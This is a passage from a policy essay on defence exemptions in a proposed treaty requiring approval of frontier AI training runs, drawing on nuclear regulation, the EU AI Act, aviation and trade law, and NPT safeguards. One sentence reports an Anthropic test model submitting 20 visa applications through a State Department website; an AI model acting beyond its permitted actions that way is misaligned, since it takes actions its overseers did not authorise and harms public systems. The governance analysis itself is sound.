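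The department argued that the change would cost too much for an uncertain gain, and it was hard to settle whether the department or its contractor should hold the licence. The safety board also opposed the plan, telling Congress that the weapons sites needed no further regulator. No new disaster pushed Congress to act. Outside licensing failed for lack of political interest rather than because of the pilots, which had gone fairly well.

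A later case supports this reading. In 1998 Congress ordered the Department of Energy to obtain a Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licence for a plant in South Carolina that would turn surplus weapons plutonium into reactor fuel. The NRC authorised the contractor to build it in 2005. The department cancelled the plant in 2018 because of its cost, but by then an outside regulator had spent years reviewing a government project meant to handle weapons material.

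### Internal regulators that worked

Naval Reactors, the office responsible for the US Navy's nuclear propulsion, is the best counterexample. It designs the reactors, trains their operators and enforces its own safety rules without an outside licence. By its own account, the programme has logged more than 7,000 reactor-years without a reactor accident. Congress's auditors reviewed its sites in 1991 and found no significant deficiencies, at a time when the FBI was investigating Rocky Flats, a government nuclear weapons plant.

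The director of the US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme has unusual independence. Admiral Hyman Rickover, who founded the programme, ran it for more than 30 years. Members of Congress protected him, and forced the Navy to reconsider when it twice passed him over for promotion. President Reagan's order of 1982 then gave each director an eight-year term and a post in both the Navy and the Department of Energy. An admiral who wants a ship at sea sooner can't simply overrule the director. The programme also has its own engineers, who know the reactors as well as the builders do. It has sent new designs to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission for advice, although the commission could not reject them.

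The American programme combined self-regulation with long tenure, expert staff and attention from Congress. Self-regulation alone doesn't explain its safety record, because the Soviet navy also policed its own reactors and had several accidents, including a 1985 refuelling explosion that killed ten people.

Britain uses both internal and external regulators for its military nuclear programme. The Defence Nuclear Safety Regulator is part of the Ministry of Defence but reports through a separate safety authority instead of the officers who run the submarines. The civilian nuclear regulator has licensed the warhead factories at Aldermaston and Burghfield since 1997, and it oversees safety at the sites but not the warhead's design. In 2018 it prosecuted the sites' operator over an electrical accident, and a court fined the company £1 million. The internal regulator has been less open. Small amounts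 of radioactivity appeared in the cooling water of the navy's test reactor in Scotland in January 2012, but Parliament did not hear about it until March 2014. The ministry later stopped publishing the regulator's annual reports, which had warned for years about a shortage of nuclear engineers.

The British warhead factories are the more useful precedent for AI, because a civilian body there can veto part of a secret programme. This arrangement worked because the drafters could separate the safety of a building from the secret inside it. A similar division for a training run would let a regulator check the data centre's security, the number of computing operations and the shutdown procedures without reading the training data. Judging whether the model is dangerous would be harder, since the tests may reveal what the ministry wants the model to do.

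Some features of Naval Reactors could carry over to an AI regulator. A defence ministry could appoint a chief of model safety for eight years, with a staff of engineers and a separate reporting line to the top of government, and have them report to legislators with security clearances. After *Trump v. Slaughter*, an American president could still fire them, so their job security would depend on support in Congress, as Rickover's did.

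Other features of naval reactors would not carry over to AI. Naval engineers agree on what a reactor accident is and can measure how close they are to one, but AI has no comparable agreed test. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist quoted in the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), points out that evaluators often check only an agent's final answer and can miss a serious mistake along the way. The sailors who run a reactor sleep a few metres from it, and foreign ports would close to the fleet after a serious leak, whereas a dangerous model could do its harm far from the people who trained it. Naval reactors also change slowly, while a frontier training run is usually larger than any before it.

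In the earlier illustration, an internal regulator good enough to raise the national key's chance of stopping a dangerous run from 0.05 to 0.4 would cut the chance of a miss under a defence exemption from 0.95 to 0.6. That is a large improvement from a few good appointments, but most dangerous runs would still get through.

### American arrangements at the end of 2026

The United States has no AI regulator that can refuse approval to companies or to the government itself. The closest it has to a technical examiner is a small centre in the Commerce Department that tests models companies volunteer. The administration renamed it from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), to match Trump's preferred term for AI.

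The centre's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to the Associated Press. In April the government hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the centre had no permanent head in November. It has also stopped publishing its test results. Two former officials told the news agency that the White House had recently asked staff to report informally to one of its offices. Some observers think this could bring the centre more money and influence, but it also brings the examiners closer to the president, who commands the Pentagon.

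National security agencies handle most of the new oversight. Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 told a group led by the National Security Agency (NSA) to design a framework under which companies give the government access to new models for up to 30 days before release (De Mooy, *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, 2026). The framework is voluntary and gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026). The administration finished it in August and does not plan to publish it (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*).

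Semafor's column *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* defends the secrecy because the science of testing is too young for there to be much to hide. It argues that the review mainly gives the government a head start on what is coming, including for offensive cyber operations. If that is right, the examiners are also prospective users. The NSA is part of the Department of Defense.

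The government can still stop a company when it wants to. De Mooy reports that an export control order shut down Anthropic's frontier models for nineteen days over the summer, without published criteria. But export controls restrict foreign access, so they would hardly affect a ministry using its own model on its own network.

In October Trump created the Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal AI policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. Its vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson of the FTC, Scott Kupor of the federal personnel office, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth is also a member, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. The Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that the group answers to Trump and his chief of staff.

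It is unclear what legal powers the Force has. According to El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?*, nothing the government had released when Trump announced the Force gave it a role in enforcing the voluntary accord that six AI companies had signed in September. A few days later, after Anthropic disclosed that one of its test models had submitted 20 visa applications through a State Department website, the Force declared that companies must report such incidents at once and that this was "not optional". Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, point out that the Force named no penalty or means of enforcement. According to the Hindustan Times, its charter proposes to examine whether the law should require companies to report security breaches, which implies that no federal law clearly does so yet.

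The Force adopted the charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period that should end in mid-February 2027. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that Michael will build the system companies will use to report incidents. The members discussed no new laws or rules at that meeting.

On 3 December officials met the companies and agreed on the dates listed in Channel NewsAsia's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies are to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by the end of 2026. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum standards for internal controls, and they will aim to have independent board committees review their compliance. These commitments are useful, but the companies choose the auditors and the accord has no legal force.

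The Force would do better than a civilian regulator on two of the five conditions, because Clayton and Michael have clearances and staff who can read any classified file. But Michael's department is the likely applicant, the president can dismiss everyone involved, and nobody has the power to refuse approval or impose a penalty. The accord and the reporting rule apply only to companies, so neither would require the Pentagon to tell anyone if it trained a model in its own data centre with its own staff. The topics reported for the Force's review include cybersecurity, civil liberties and the dangers of excessive regulation, but not models that the government trains for itself.

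## How defence exemptions are written, and how work moves in and out of them

American AI rules don't cover the Pentagon's training runs because nobody included them. A dual-key treaty would have to be more explicit, since governments would want to know before signing how much of their defence work it covered. Other fields have four main kinds of defence exemption, which depend on the purpose of the work, who carries it out, the state's own view of its security, or a waiver signed by the head of government. The choice affects who can challenge a claim to an exemption, and whether the exemption still applies once the tax office starts using the defence ministry's model.

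### Exemption by purpose

The European Union's AI Act exempts AI systems by purpose. *Article 2* excludes any system sold, put into service or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". It doesn't matter what kind of organisation does the work, so companies can qualify as well as armies. ECNL (2022), the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, found it unclear whether an earlier draft would cover a company that built a military system on its own initiative, before any government had ordered one. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended other parts of Article 2 in July 2026 but did not change the military clause.

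The word "exclusively" is the main limit on the EU AI Act's defence exemption. Under Recital 24, one of the explanatory paragraphs that help courts interpret the Act, the Act covers any system that a developer markets for both military and civilian purposes. A civilian system that a ministry later uses for defence falls outside the Act for that use only.

EU countries decide what their security interests are, but they don't have the final say on whether EU law applies. The European Commission's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, which are not binding, cite rulings of the EU's Court of Justice that national security does not cover road safety or the administration of justice. The Court has also held that a state can't escape EU law just by saying that a measure is for national security. A tax office that used the ministry's model to find mistakes in tax returns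 probably couldn't claim the national security exemption.

The Court may also narrow the clause. Vogiatzoglou (2024), in *The AI Act National Security Exception*, notes that a 2020 ruling on retaining communications data limited the national-security exception to purely governmental activity. The AI Act extends the exception to private companies, which arguably conflicts with higher-ranking EU law. Until somebody brings a case, the Commission and national authorities must enforce the clause's limits, and Vogiatzoglou expects some governments to stretch it to areas like border management.

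The imaginary ministry's training run would fall outside the Act even without the military exemption. The Act's duties for general-purpose models, including those trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, apply to providers who place a model on the EU market. The Act does not cover research, testing and development before that point. A ministry that trains a model and keeps it on its own network has not placed it on the market. It would be putting an AI system into service for its own use, which the Act normally covers, but the military exemption would then apply.

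The defence exclusion refers only to "AI systems", whereas the research exclusions refer to "AI systems or AI models". On a literal reading, a company that sold a frontier model to an army would still have to meet the duties for large models. Governments would reply that Article 2 also protects their national-security powers in general terms, and the Court would have to decide.

### Exemption by operator

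The Chicago Convention of 1944, the basic treaty on international civil aviation, exempts aircraft according to the service they belong to. Article 3 makes the treaty "applicable only to civil aircraft" and counts aircraft "used in military, customs and police services" as state aircraft. An air force plane would normally still be a state aircraft even when delivering food after an earthquake.

This kind of clause is easier to apply, because outsiders can often see who operates an aircraft but not why it is flying. It is harder to apply when contractors are involved. The United States normally treats the commercial airliners it charters to carry troops as civil aircraft, unless it specifically designates them as state aircraft. The government that hires the plane therefore has a large say in whether the exemption applies.

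The convention exempts state aircraft, but it requires governments to have "due regard for the safety of navigation of civil aircraft" when they write rules for them. No international inspector checks whether they do. In March 2014 a Scandinavian airliner that had just left Copenhagen came close to a Russian reconnaissance plane flying with its transponder off, and neighbouring governments could do little except protest. The duty still has some effect, since American military aircraft follow civil flight procedures over the high seas when their mission allows it. In an AI treaty, a similar duty would give other governments legal grounds to ask how a ministry had protected the public, but no power to stop the training.

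### Exemption by the state's own judgment

The best-known clause of this kind is Article XXI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the core treaty of the World Trade Organization (WTO). It lets a member take any action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests in matters of nuclear materials, the arms trade and supplies for the military, or in "war or other emergency in international relations". A separate paragraph lets members withhold information if they consider its disclosure harmful to those interests. In an AI treaty, a paragraph like that could do as much damage as the first, because a state could accept the duty to seek international consent and then send an almost empty file.

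Governments long disagreed about whether Article XXI was self-judging. The question reached a WTO panel after Russia restricted the transit of Ukrainian goods through its territory from 2014. Russia argued that once it had invoked the exception, the panel had nothing left to review. The panel rejected this argument in April 2019. According to the extracts in *The Russia – Traffic in Transit Panel Report* (2019), it held that the exception was "not totally 'self-judging'" and that the listed circumstances must exist as a matter of objective fact.

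The panel decided for itself that an emergency had existed between Russia and Ukraine since 2014. It then required Russia to state its security interests in good faith, clearly enough for others to assess them, and to adopt measures that were not implausible as protection for those interests. Beyond that, Russia could judge what was necessary. Russia met these requirements, so the panel found no breach. The case note *Russia—Measures Concerning Traffic in Transit* calls the report the WTO's first discussion of the security exception and says such a clean win is unusual there.

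The International Court of Justice took a similar view in 2008, in a case about a treaty on legal assistance between France and Djibouti. The treaty let a state refuse a request if it considered that its security was at stake. The Court accepted that France had wide discretion but required it to act in good faith, and found that France had breached the treaty by not giving Djibouti its reasons for refusing.

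Governments can also lose under the panel's test. In 2020 another WTO panel accepted that a rupture with Qatar justified some of Saudi Arabia's measures. It did not accept this defence for Saudi Arabia's refusal to prosecute a broadcaster that pirated Qatari sports coverage, because it saw no plausible link between that refusal and security. Two years later, panels ruled that no emergency justified the steel and aluminium tariffs that the United States had imposed in 2018.

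The United States has never accepted this approach. Herbert Smith Freehills' *Landmark ruling on the WTO national security exception* notes that the United States and Saudi Arabia were both relying on the self-judging reading in disputes pending in 2019. After the steel rulings, Washington repeated that only it could judge its own security, and it made the same argument in 2025 when China complained about new tariffs. It also appealed the steel rulings to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has had too few members to hear cases since December 2019 because the United States blocked new appointments. A panel report has no legal force while an appeal is pending, so the United States has not had to comply with the rulings it lost.

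An international key could fail in the same way if a state's objection suspended the agency's decision. It would also need to work much faster than the panel did. The panel reported in April 2019, about 930 days after Ukraine complained in September 2016, while the ministry's training run takes 90 days.

### Exemption by waiver

Some American environmental laws apply to federal sites by default but let the president exempt a site for a limited time. The law on hazardous waste allows this if the president finds it in the "paramount interest of the United States". An exemption lasts at most one year, but the president can renew it. Congress must receive an annual report on exemptions.

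The best-known example is the secret Air Force base near Groom Lake in Nevada, often called Area 51. In 1994 injured workers and the widows of two others sued. According to AP (2003), the widows, Helen Frost and Stella Kasza, alleged that toxic materials at the base harmed their husbands. The EPA inspected the base between December 1994 and March 1995. The workers wanted the results, and a federal judge held that the waste law had no exception for classified information. The judge gave the agency time to ask President Clinton for an exemption, and he signed one on 29 September 1995.

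Clinton's waiver, published in the Federal Register as *Presidential Determination on Classified Information Concerning the Air Force's Operating Location* (1995), lifted only those waste rules that would disclose classified information to unauthorised people. The base still had to handle its waste lawfully, and EPA inspectors had been inside, but the workers could not find out what they had breathed. According to ELR's summary of *Kasza v. Browner*, a federal appeals court ended both suits in 1998 because of the waiver and the government's privilege to keep state secrets out of court.

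Because of the one-year limit, presidents had to keep renewing the waiver. When President Bush extended it in September 2003, the Associated Press described it as renewed yearly. *Presidents and DoD Hide Behind Secrecy Shield at Area 51*, by POGO, a group that monitors government misconduct, lists another renewal in 2004. What happened afterwards is unclear. In a 2022 records request, *1994-1997 EPA Reports on Area 51 / Groom Lake / Nellis*, the reporter Matthew Phelan argued that the 2003 waiver was the last one published and that the inspection reports should therefore be public. The EPA replied that it had no such records.

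In April 2026 President Trump's *Presidential Determination Concerning the Air Force's Jet Fighter Training Operations* exempted training flights over Idaho, Oregon and Nevada for a year from federal, state and local water-pollution rules, and from the penalties and procedures that enforce them. It kept two sections of the water law in force because Congress had not given the president power to waive them.

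Both presidents acted after citizens had gone to court. A waiver of this kind therefore tends to come when enforcement might succeed, and the official who signs it also commands the armed forces. But its advantage over the other clauses is that the site stays under the ordinary rules until a named person signs a document that others can usually read. Legislators can also specify in advance rules that nobody may waive.

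### Where the AI rules stand

Like the AI Act, the Council of Europe's convention on AI limits its coverage of defence. The Council, a human-rights organisation with 46 member states, opened the convention for signature in September 2024. It is aimed first at public authorities, such as ministries, and at private actors working for them, but it excludes national defence entirely and does not require states to apply it when they are protecting their national security. Vogiatzoglou notes that the drafters paired the security exemption with a reminder of states' human-rights obligations, which continue to apply under other treaties. Those obligations could restrict what a ministry does with a model, but they don't require anyone's consent to train it.

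The UN General Assembly drew a similar line in August 2025, when it set up a scientific panel of 40 experts and a regular dialogue between governments on AI, both limited to non-military matters. Neither body approves or inspects anything. But the panel is the obvious place to build shared knowledge of frontier risks, and a government could decline to discuss its largest training run there by calling it military. Several proposals for a frontier AI treaty are also limited to civilian AI.

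The California and New York laws contain no general defence exemption, but legislators wrote them for companies. Both put their heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, a threshold that makes little sense for a ministry. Even if their definitions covered a Pentagon run, federal immunity would keep the laws from applying to it. California's definition of catastrophic risk also excludes "lawful activity of the federal government", so a company that supplies the Pentagon need not plan for harm that the Pentagon lawfully causes with the company's model.

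None of these rules covers a classified government training run. According to the AI Act's recital, public international law is the better framework for military AI, and that law limits how armies use weapons. But *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) found no binding standards for how states design, validate or deploy military AI systems, so a project that leaves the civilian rules doesn't come under equivalent military ones.

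### The ministry's model under each clause

A dual-key treaty could borrow any of the four clauses, with different results for the ministry's run of 2.7 × 10²⁶ operations, for the tax office that later uses the model, and for a company that trains a model for the ministry.

| Basis of the exemption | The ministry trains a model | The tax office starts using it | A company trains a model under a defence contract |
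|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose, as in the EU AI Act | Exempt if the ministry plans only defence uses | Exemption ends for this use | Exempt if the model has no civilian customers |
| Operator, as in the Chicago Convention | Exempt | Exempt if ownership counts, covered if the user counts | Depends on whether the contractor counts as part of the armed forces |
| The state's own judgment, as in GATT | Exempt, subject to a later challenge | Exempt until a challenge succeeds | Exempt, subject to a later challenge |
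| Waiver, as at Groom Lake | Covered unless the head of government signs | Covered if the waiver names only the military site | Covered if waivers are available only for government sites |

A purpose clause gives the ministry a reason not to consider civilian uses, such as work for the tax office, before training. If its plans mention civilian agencies before the run, the purpose is not exclusively military and the ministry needs approval, but if the idea first comes up a month after the run ends, the training was exempt when it happened.

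An operator clause avoids arguments about intentions, but it can exempt too much. If ownership decides whether a model is exempt, the ministry could provide the model to the whole government from its own data centre without seeking approval. Using the Chicago Convention's list of services would not solve this neatly, because customs is on the list and Britain collects customs duties and taxes through a single department. A model can also answer a soldier and a tax inspector at once, whereas an aircraft serves one user at a time.

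Under a clause modelled on GATT, reviewers would probably accept the claim for the training run, because supplying the military is among the listed circumstances. They would have a much stronger case against the tax office's use, but by then the ministry would have had the model for months or years.

If the treaty required waivers to be published, other governments would at least know there was something to ask about. A waiver would do little to slow the ministry, since four 90-day runs fit into a year. A waiver as narrow as Groom Lake's would keep only the file secret and leave the safety rules in force, whereas one as broad as the Air Force's 2026 waiver would remove most of the rules.

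### Training under a defence contract

Companies could also use the exemption. Suppose an ordinary application takes six months and a defence ministry offers to commission a company's next training run, of 3 × 10²⁶ operations. The company could start at once. A year later it could spend another 10²⁵ operations adapting the model for office work and sell the result. If the treaty counts only the new operations, the civilian version uses a tenth of a 10²⁶ threshold, and the company never has to apply for approval.

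The word "exclusively" makes this harder, because the company has to give up civilian customers while it relies on the exemption. Vogiatzoglou argues that firms serving both markets would have to build at least two kinds of system, one that complies with the AI Act and one that doesn't, and that military-only systems may not be profitable. This is a good argument for companies, which recover the cost of frontier training from millions of civilian users, but a much weaker one for a ministry, which is funded from a budget. If a treaty exempted work "related to" defence, the argument would be weaker for companies too, since a small defence contract could then exempt a large commercial training run.

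Contractors have less scope for exemption under American state law. California can generally apply its ordinary laws to federal contractors if it doesn't single them out for working with the government. So a company that trained a model for the Pentagon would probably remain a frontier developer under California's law. The Pentagon could avoid this by having its own staff train the model.

### The way back to civilian use

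Under Recital 24 of the AI Act, a military system comes within the Act if someone uses it for civilian, humanitarian or law-enforcement purposes, even temporarily. The organisation that puts it to the new use must make sure it complies. In a similar example from the Commission's guidelines, a public authority that builds a system to predict fraud among recipients of household allowances and then uses it has put that system into service.

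So the Act would probably apply to the tax office's system. The duties for large general-purpose models are less certain to apply, because the ministry may never have placed the model on the market. Another recital treats a model as placed on the market when its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service, which would help the Commission if the ministry ran the system itself. The tax office would have to show that the system complied, but the ministry would hold the training records and could refuse to declassify them.

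Models that move from defence to civilian use are a bigger problem for dual-key approval than for the AI Act. The Act regulates systems when someone sells or uses them, so it can start to apply after a model is built. Dual-key approval has to come before the training run. If the tax office later asks for the defence ministry's model, regulators can still refuse the civilian use, but they can't undo a theft of the weights during training or remove a dangerous capability that the ministry already has.

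A treaty could require a late application before any exempt model enters civilian use, and count all the model's past training towards the threshold. This would catch the company that adapted its military model for office work, but not one that used its military model to write training examples for a new, smaller model, a technique known as distillation. The new model could be well below the threshold, and none of the original weights would have left the military network.

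### Whether a purpose test can work

A purpose test is easiest to apply to a system that can do only one thing. A model trained to recognise tanks in radar images has few civilian uses, and its purpose is clear from its training data. A frontier model learns from a broad mixture of text, code and images, and the same weights can plan a supply route for an army or a supermarket. Simmons-Edler and colleagues call the gap between civilian and military applications of modern AI "unusually small". They argue that oversight should depend on how a system behaves instead of its label. Their criteria cover weapons, and would tighten oversight where machine learning is necessary to a system and helps it select targets or apply force. A defence exemption would instead reduce scrutiny because a system's use is military.

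The case for purpose tests is that governments already apply them to goods with both civilian and military uses. An exporter of advanced machine tools may need a licence, for which the buyer declares how the tools will be used. Officials compare the order with the buyer's business and sometimes visit the factory afterwards. The Chemical Weapons Convention also defines what it bans largely by purpose. Officials can apply these tests without knowing a buyer's private intentions, because an order for far more equipment than a factory's products require gives them a reason to ask questions.

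Export controls sometimes fail. In the early 1980s the Japanese company Toshiba Machine sold the Soviet Union advanced milling machines that could make quieter submarine propellers, using export papers that described simpler equipment. American officials learned of the sale years later. But the machines were large objects in a known shipyard and hard to copy, whereas anyone who holds a model's weights can copy them in minutes. A change from military to civilian use may also leave no trace outside the network.

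Officials could look for similar evidence about an AI project, such as who pays for it, which network it runs on, who has accounts and what data the model is trained on. That evidence would often be enough to judge how a government is using a finished model. It is much weaker on the first day of training, when the ministry may not know whether the tax office will want the model a year later.

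## Nuclear-weapon states and the inspections they choose to accept

Officials who apply a purpose test must work out what a government is doing with its machines, chemicals or model. The Non-Proliferation Treaty applies no such test to the five nuclear-weapon states, which owe the IAEA no inspections of their own nuclear activities, civil or military, beyond those they have offered to accept. A frontier AI treaty could include a similar exception, because the governments best placed to run their own training projects would also have the most say over the treaty's text.

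### Two classes of member

Article III of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, which the UN's disarmament office (UNODA) publishes in full, begins with the words "Each non-nuclear-weapon State Party". Those states' safeguards cover peaceful nuclear material under their control, both at home and abroad. Each state had to negotiate an agreement with the IAEA and bring it into force within eighteen months of starting talks.

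The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires non-nuclear-weapon states to accept safeguards, but it doesn't require this of the nuclear-weapon states. Article I forbids the nuclear-weapon states to give nuclear weapons to anyone or to help other countries make them, and Article VI commits them to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. Article III does bind them as exporters, because no member may supply nuclear material to a non-nuclear-weapon state for peaceful purposes unless safeguards will apply to it. If an American company ships reactor fuel to Japan, inspectors will account for it there, but Article III doesn't require safeguards on fuel the company sells to a power station in Ohio.

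This difference has a logic, since the five never promised to do without nuclear weapons and inspectors would have no such promise to check.

Article IX of the treaty doesn't name the five nuclear-weapon states but defines them as those that had "manufactured and exploded" a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The United States first did so in 1945, the Soviet Union in 1949, Britain in 1952 and France in 1960. China first tested a device on 16 October 1964 and India on 18 May 1974, according to a timeline by the American broadcaster KVIA. China therefore qualified by a little over two years, while India could join only by giving up its weapons. South Africa joined that way in 1991, after dismantling six bombs it had built but never tested.

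The treaty opened for signature on 1 July 1968, eighteen months after the cut-off, so no government could rush a test to qualify. It was also easy to tell which states had qualified, because every newly nuclear state up to then had tested in the open air, where fallout revealed the explosion.

The two classes are very hard to change. An amendment needs the votes of a majority of members, including all five nuclear-weapon states, so any one of the five can block it. The treaty originally ran for 25 years, which gave the other members some leverage, but in 1995 they agreed to extend it indefinitely. Members also resist creating a class in between. At a preparatory meeting in 2025, the chair suggested that reporting by non-nuclear-weapon states should take account of whether they rely on an ally's nuclear weapons for protection. Australia objected that this would create a third category of state,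 according to Hiroshima Prefecture's annual report on disarmament (2026), and the meeting did not adopt the document.

### The complaints of the 1960s

West Germany and Japan had growing nuclear industries in the 1960s, and their main objection to inspections was commercial. Their companies would have to open their plants to foreign inspectors, who might pass on industrial secrets, and would lose time and money during each visit. American and British manufacturers, who competed with them for reactor orders, would have neither problem. The political opposition was bitter too, and Franz Josef Strauss, West Germany's finance minister, compared the Non-Proliferation Treaty to the Versailles settlement imposed on Germany by the victors in 1919.

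The negotiators addressed some of these complaints in the text. Article III requires safeguards to avoid hampering a member's economic or technological development. The preamble supports the use of instruments at "certain strategic points". West German researchers at Karlsruhe had promoted this idea because inspectors would learn less about a factory from a few instruments at fixed places than from walking through it.

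As the other concession, President Johnson promised on 2 December 1967 that once safeguards applied under the treaty, the United States would let the IAEA apply them to all American nuclear activities except those with direct national security significance. Britain made a similar offer two days later. The aim was to give American and British companies the same burden as their competitors. Neither government claimed that the inspections would make the world safer, and they could hardly expose a secret American weapons program, since the United States made its bombs openly.

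Both governments took a long time to deliver. West Germany ratified the treaty in 1975 and Japan in 1976, and safeguards agreements covering both were in force by the end of 1977. The American agreement took effect in December 1980, thirteen years after Johnson's speech and three years after the countries it was meant to reassure had accepted inspection.

### How a voluntary-offer agreement works

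The state first sends the IAEA a list of eligible facilities. The American list excludes any facility associated with activities of direct national security significance. The United States can add or remove sites "as it deems appropriate", so in practice it decides for itself which facilities the exclusion covers. The list has included well over 200 facilities, most of them commercial power reactors.

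The IAEA can then apply safeguards only at sites on the list, and it has no duty to choose any. For the sites it picks, the state provides design information and accounting records, and inspectors check them against the material, much as they would in Japan.

The state can also take a facility off the list or withdraw material from safeguards. It has to notify the IAEA in advance but doesn't need the agency's consent. In 1998 the British government said it would stop withdrawing material for weapons, limit other withdrawals to small quantities unsuitable for explosives, and publish the details. A later government could reverse that policy without breaching the agreement.

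The five agreements differ mainly in how much the state offers. The American and British agreements cover everything civil except what is excluded for national security, while the French, Russian and Chinese agreements cover only what the state designates. Hiroshima Prefecture gives the number of facilities under safeguards in each country in 2024, from the IAEA's annual report.

| State | Agreement in force since | What the state offers | Facilities under IAEA safeguards in 2024 |
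|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 1978, replaced at the end of 2020 after Britain left the EU's nuclear agency, Euratom | Civil facilities, with national-security exclusions | 3 (one enrichment plant, two stores) |
| United States | 1980 | All facilities except those of direct national security significance | 1 (a store) |
| France | 1981 | Material that France designates | 3 (enrichment, reprocessing and fuel fabrication) |
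| Soviet Union, now Russia | 1985 | Peaceful facilities that Moscow designates | 1 (a store) |
| China | 1989 | Peaceful facilities that Beijing designates | 2 (one power reactor, one enrichment plant) |

The total for the five countries is ten facilities, the same as the year before, according to the Japan Atomic Energy Agency (JAEA, 2026). In 2024 the IAEA checked more than 1,300 facilities and other locations worldwide, so the five countries accounted for less than 1% of them. They have about 250 power reactors, more than half of the world's, but the IAEA had selected only one, in China.

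Secrecy is only part of the reason the IAEA inspects so few facilities in nuclear-weapon states. France had 17 facilities open to regular inspection in 2024, and the agency inspected three. It has a limited number of inspectors, and it needs them in countries where missing material could mean a new nuclear-armed state. The complaint that inspections put companies in non-nuclear-weapon states at a commercial disadvantage was therefore never fully resolved, since a Japanese power company still hosts inspectors regularly and an American one almost never does.

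France also shows that a nuclear-weapon state can accept wider inspection. It told a treaty conference in 2022 that Euratom inspects all French facilities holding civil nuclear material. Euratom's safeguards do not cover material in use for defence, but in the civil sector neither France nor the inspectors choose only a few sites to inspect.

Each of the five nuclear-weapon states has added a second agreement, an additional protocol, which in other countries gives the IAEA more information and access to more places. The American protocol has access provisions similar to those that non-nuclear-weapon states accept, but it also has a national-security exclusion that Washington applies at its own discretion. According to Hiroshima Prefecture, the British and French protocols allow more limited access, and the Russian and Chinese ones have no access provisions.

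### What the IAEA can conclude

The IAEA publishes a conclusion for each group of states every year. For 75 of the countries with both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an additional protocol, it concluded in 2024 that "all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities". It has reached that conclusion about Japan every year since 2003, according to Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority (2026). To reach this conclusion, the agency has to look for undeclared material as well as count declared material.

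The IAEA's conclusion for the five nuclear-weapon states is much narrower. It reports that material under safeguards in "selected facilities" stayed in peaceful activities "or had been withdrawn from safeguards as provided for in the agreements". This would be true even if a government had given proper notice and then moved all of the material into warheads. Inspectors can establish that nothing left the ten facilities without notice, but they can't establish what happened at other facilities or to material after a permitted withdrawal.

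The conclusion for 2025 was the same for all five nuclear-weapon states, according to *الوكالة الذرية تكشف الحساب النووي للعالم*, a report by the Egyptian news site Sada El-Balad. A voluntary offer of AI data centres for inspection would be open to the same objection, because a ministry could list its civilian sites and train its model elsewhere.

The inspections are still useful because they give the agency practice at enrichment and reprocessing plants, which are the hardest to safeguard. The American site holds plutonium that the United States has declared surplus to its weapons programme, so inspectors there can confirm that the material has not gone back into bombs while it remains under safeguards. But a government that offers one store can present itself as open to inspection, and readers of the phrase "safeguards apply in all five nuclear-weapon states" could easily believe that inspectors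 know far more than they do.

### India divides its own reactors

India built nuclear weapons outside the treaty, and for three decades after its 1974 test most suppliers refused to sell it reactors or fuel. In July 2005 India and the United States announced a bargain. India would separate its civil nuclear programme from its military one and put the civil part under IAEA safeguards, and Washington would work to reopen nuclear trade.

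The Indian government published its separation plan in 2006. Of 22 power reactors in operation or under construction, it declared 14 civil and kept eight outside safeguards. Six of the 14 were already under safeguards or due to be, because foreign suppliers had insisted on it, so the plan brought eight more under safeguards. India also kept its fast breeder reactors, which can produce plutonium well suited to weapons, on the military side, and reserved the right to classify any reactor it built later.

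India's division of its reactors into civil and military had little to do with what the reactors did. Several reactors in each group had the same 220-megawatt Indian design, and the military ones also supplied electricity to the public grid. The Indian government divided them mainly by judging for itself whether safeguards at a site would harm national security. Critics in Pakistan and the United States argued that imported fuel for the civil reactors would also free India's own scarce uranium for weapons. The governments that control nuclear exports still made an exception for India in September 2008, and its new safeguards agreement took effect in 2009.

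Once India had made its choice, though, it had less freedom than the five. The IAEA applies safeguards to every facility India has put under the agreement, rather than choosing some from a list. They end at a facility only when India and the agency jointly decide that it is no longer usable for nuclear purposes. The agreement's preamble mentions unspecified "corrective measures" that India may take if foreign suppliers cut off its fuel, and lawyers have argued about what that allows. But the IAEA's 2024 conclusion for India was that the items under safeguards "remained in peaceful activities", without the clause about withdrawn material that it needs for the five.

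Under India's model, a government would divide its AI data centres into civil and military once, and outsiders would then inspect all the civil ones permanently. That is better than a list the government can edit. The division works for reactors because they stay where they are and a new military one takes years to build. A training run is much easier to move. The ministry with 100,000 chips could train its model in the military data centres, then copy the finished weights to the civil ones in an afternoon, and inspectors there would find only the completed model.

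### What the exemption removes

Exempting the five nuclear-weapon states did limited damage to the treaty's main aim, which was to stop nuclear weapons spreading to more countries. If the United States moves plutonium from a power station into a warhead, the world has another warhead but no new nuclear-armed state. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb by the 1970s, but nine have it today. The treaty helped keep the number down, as did American security guarantees, which persuaded several allies to do without the bomb.

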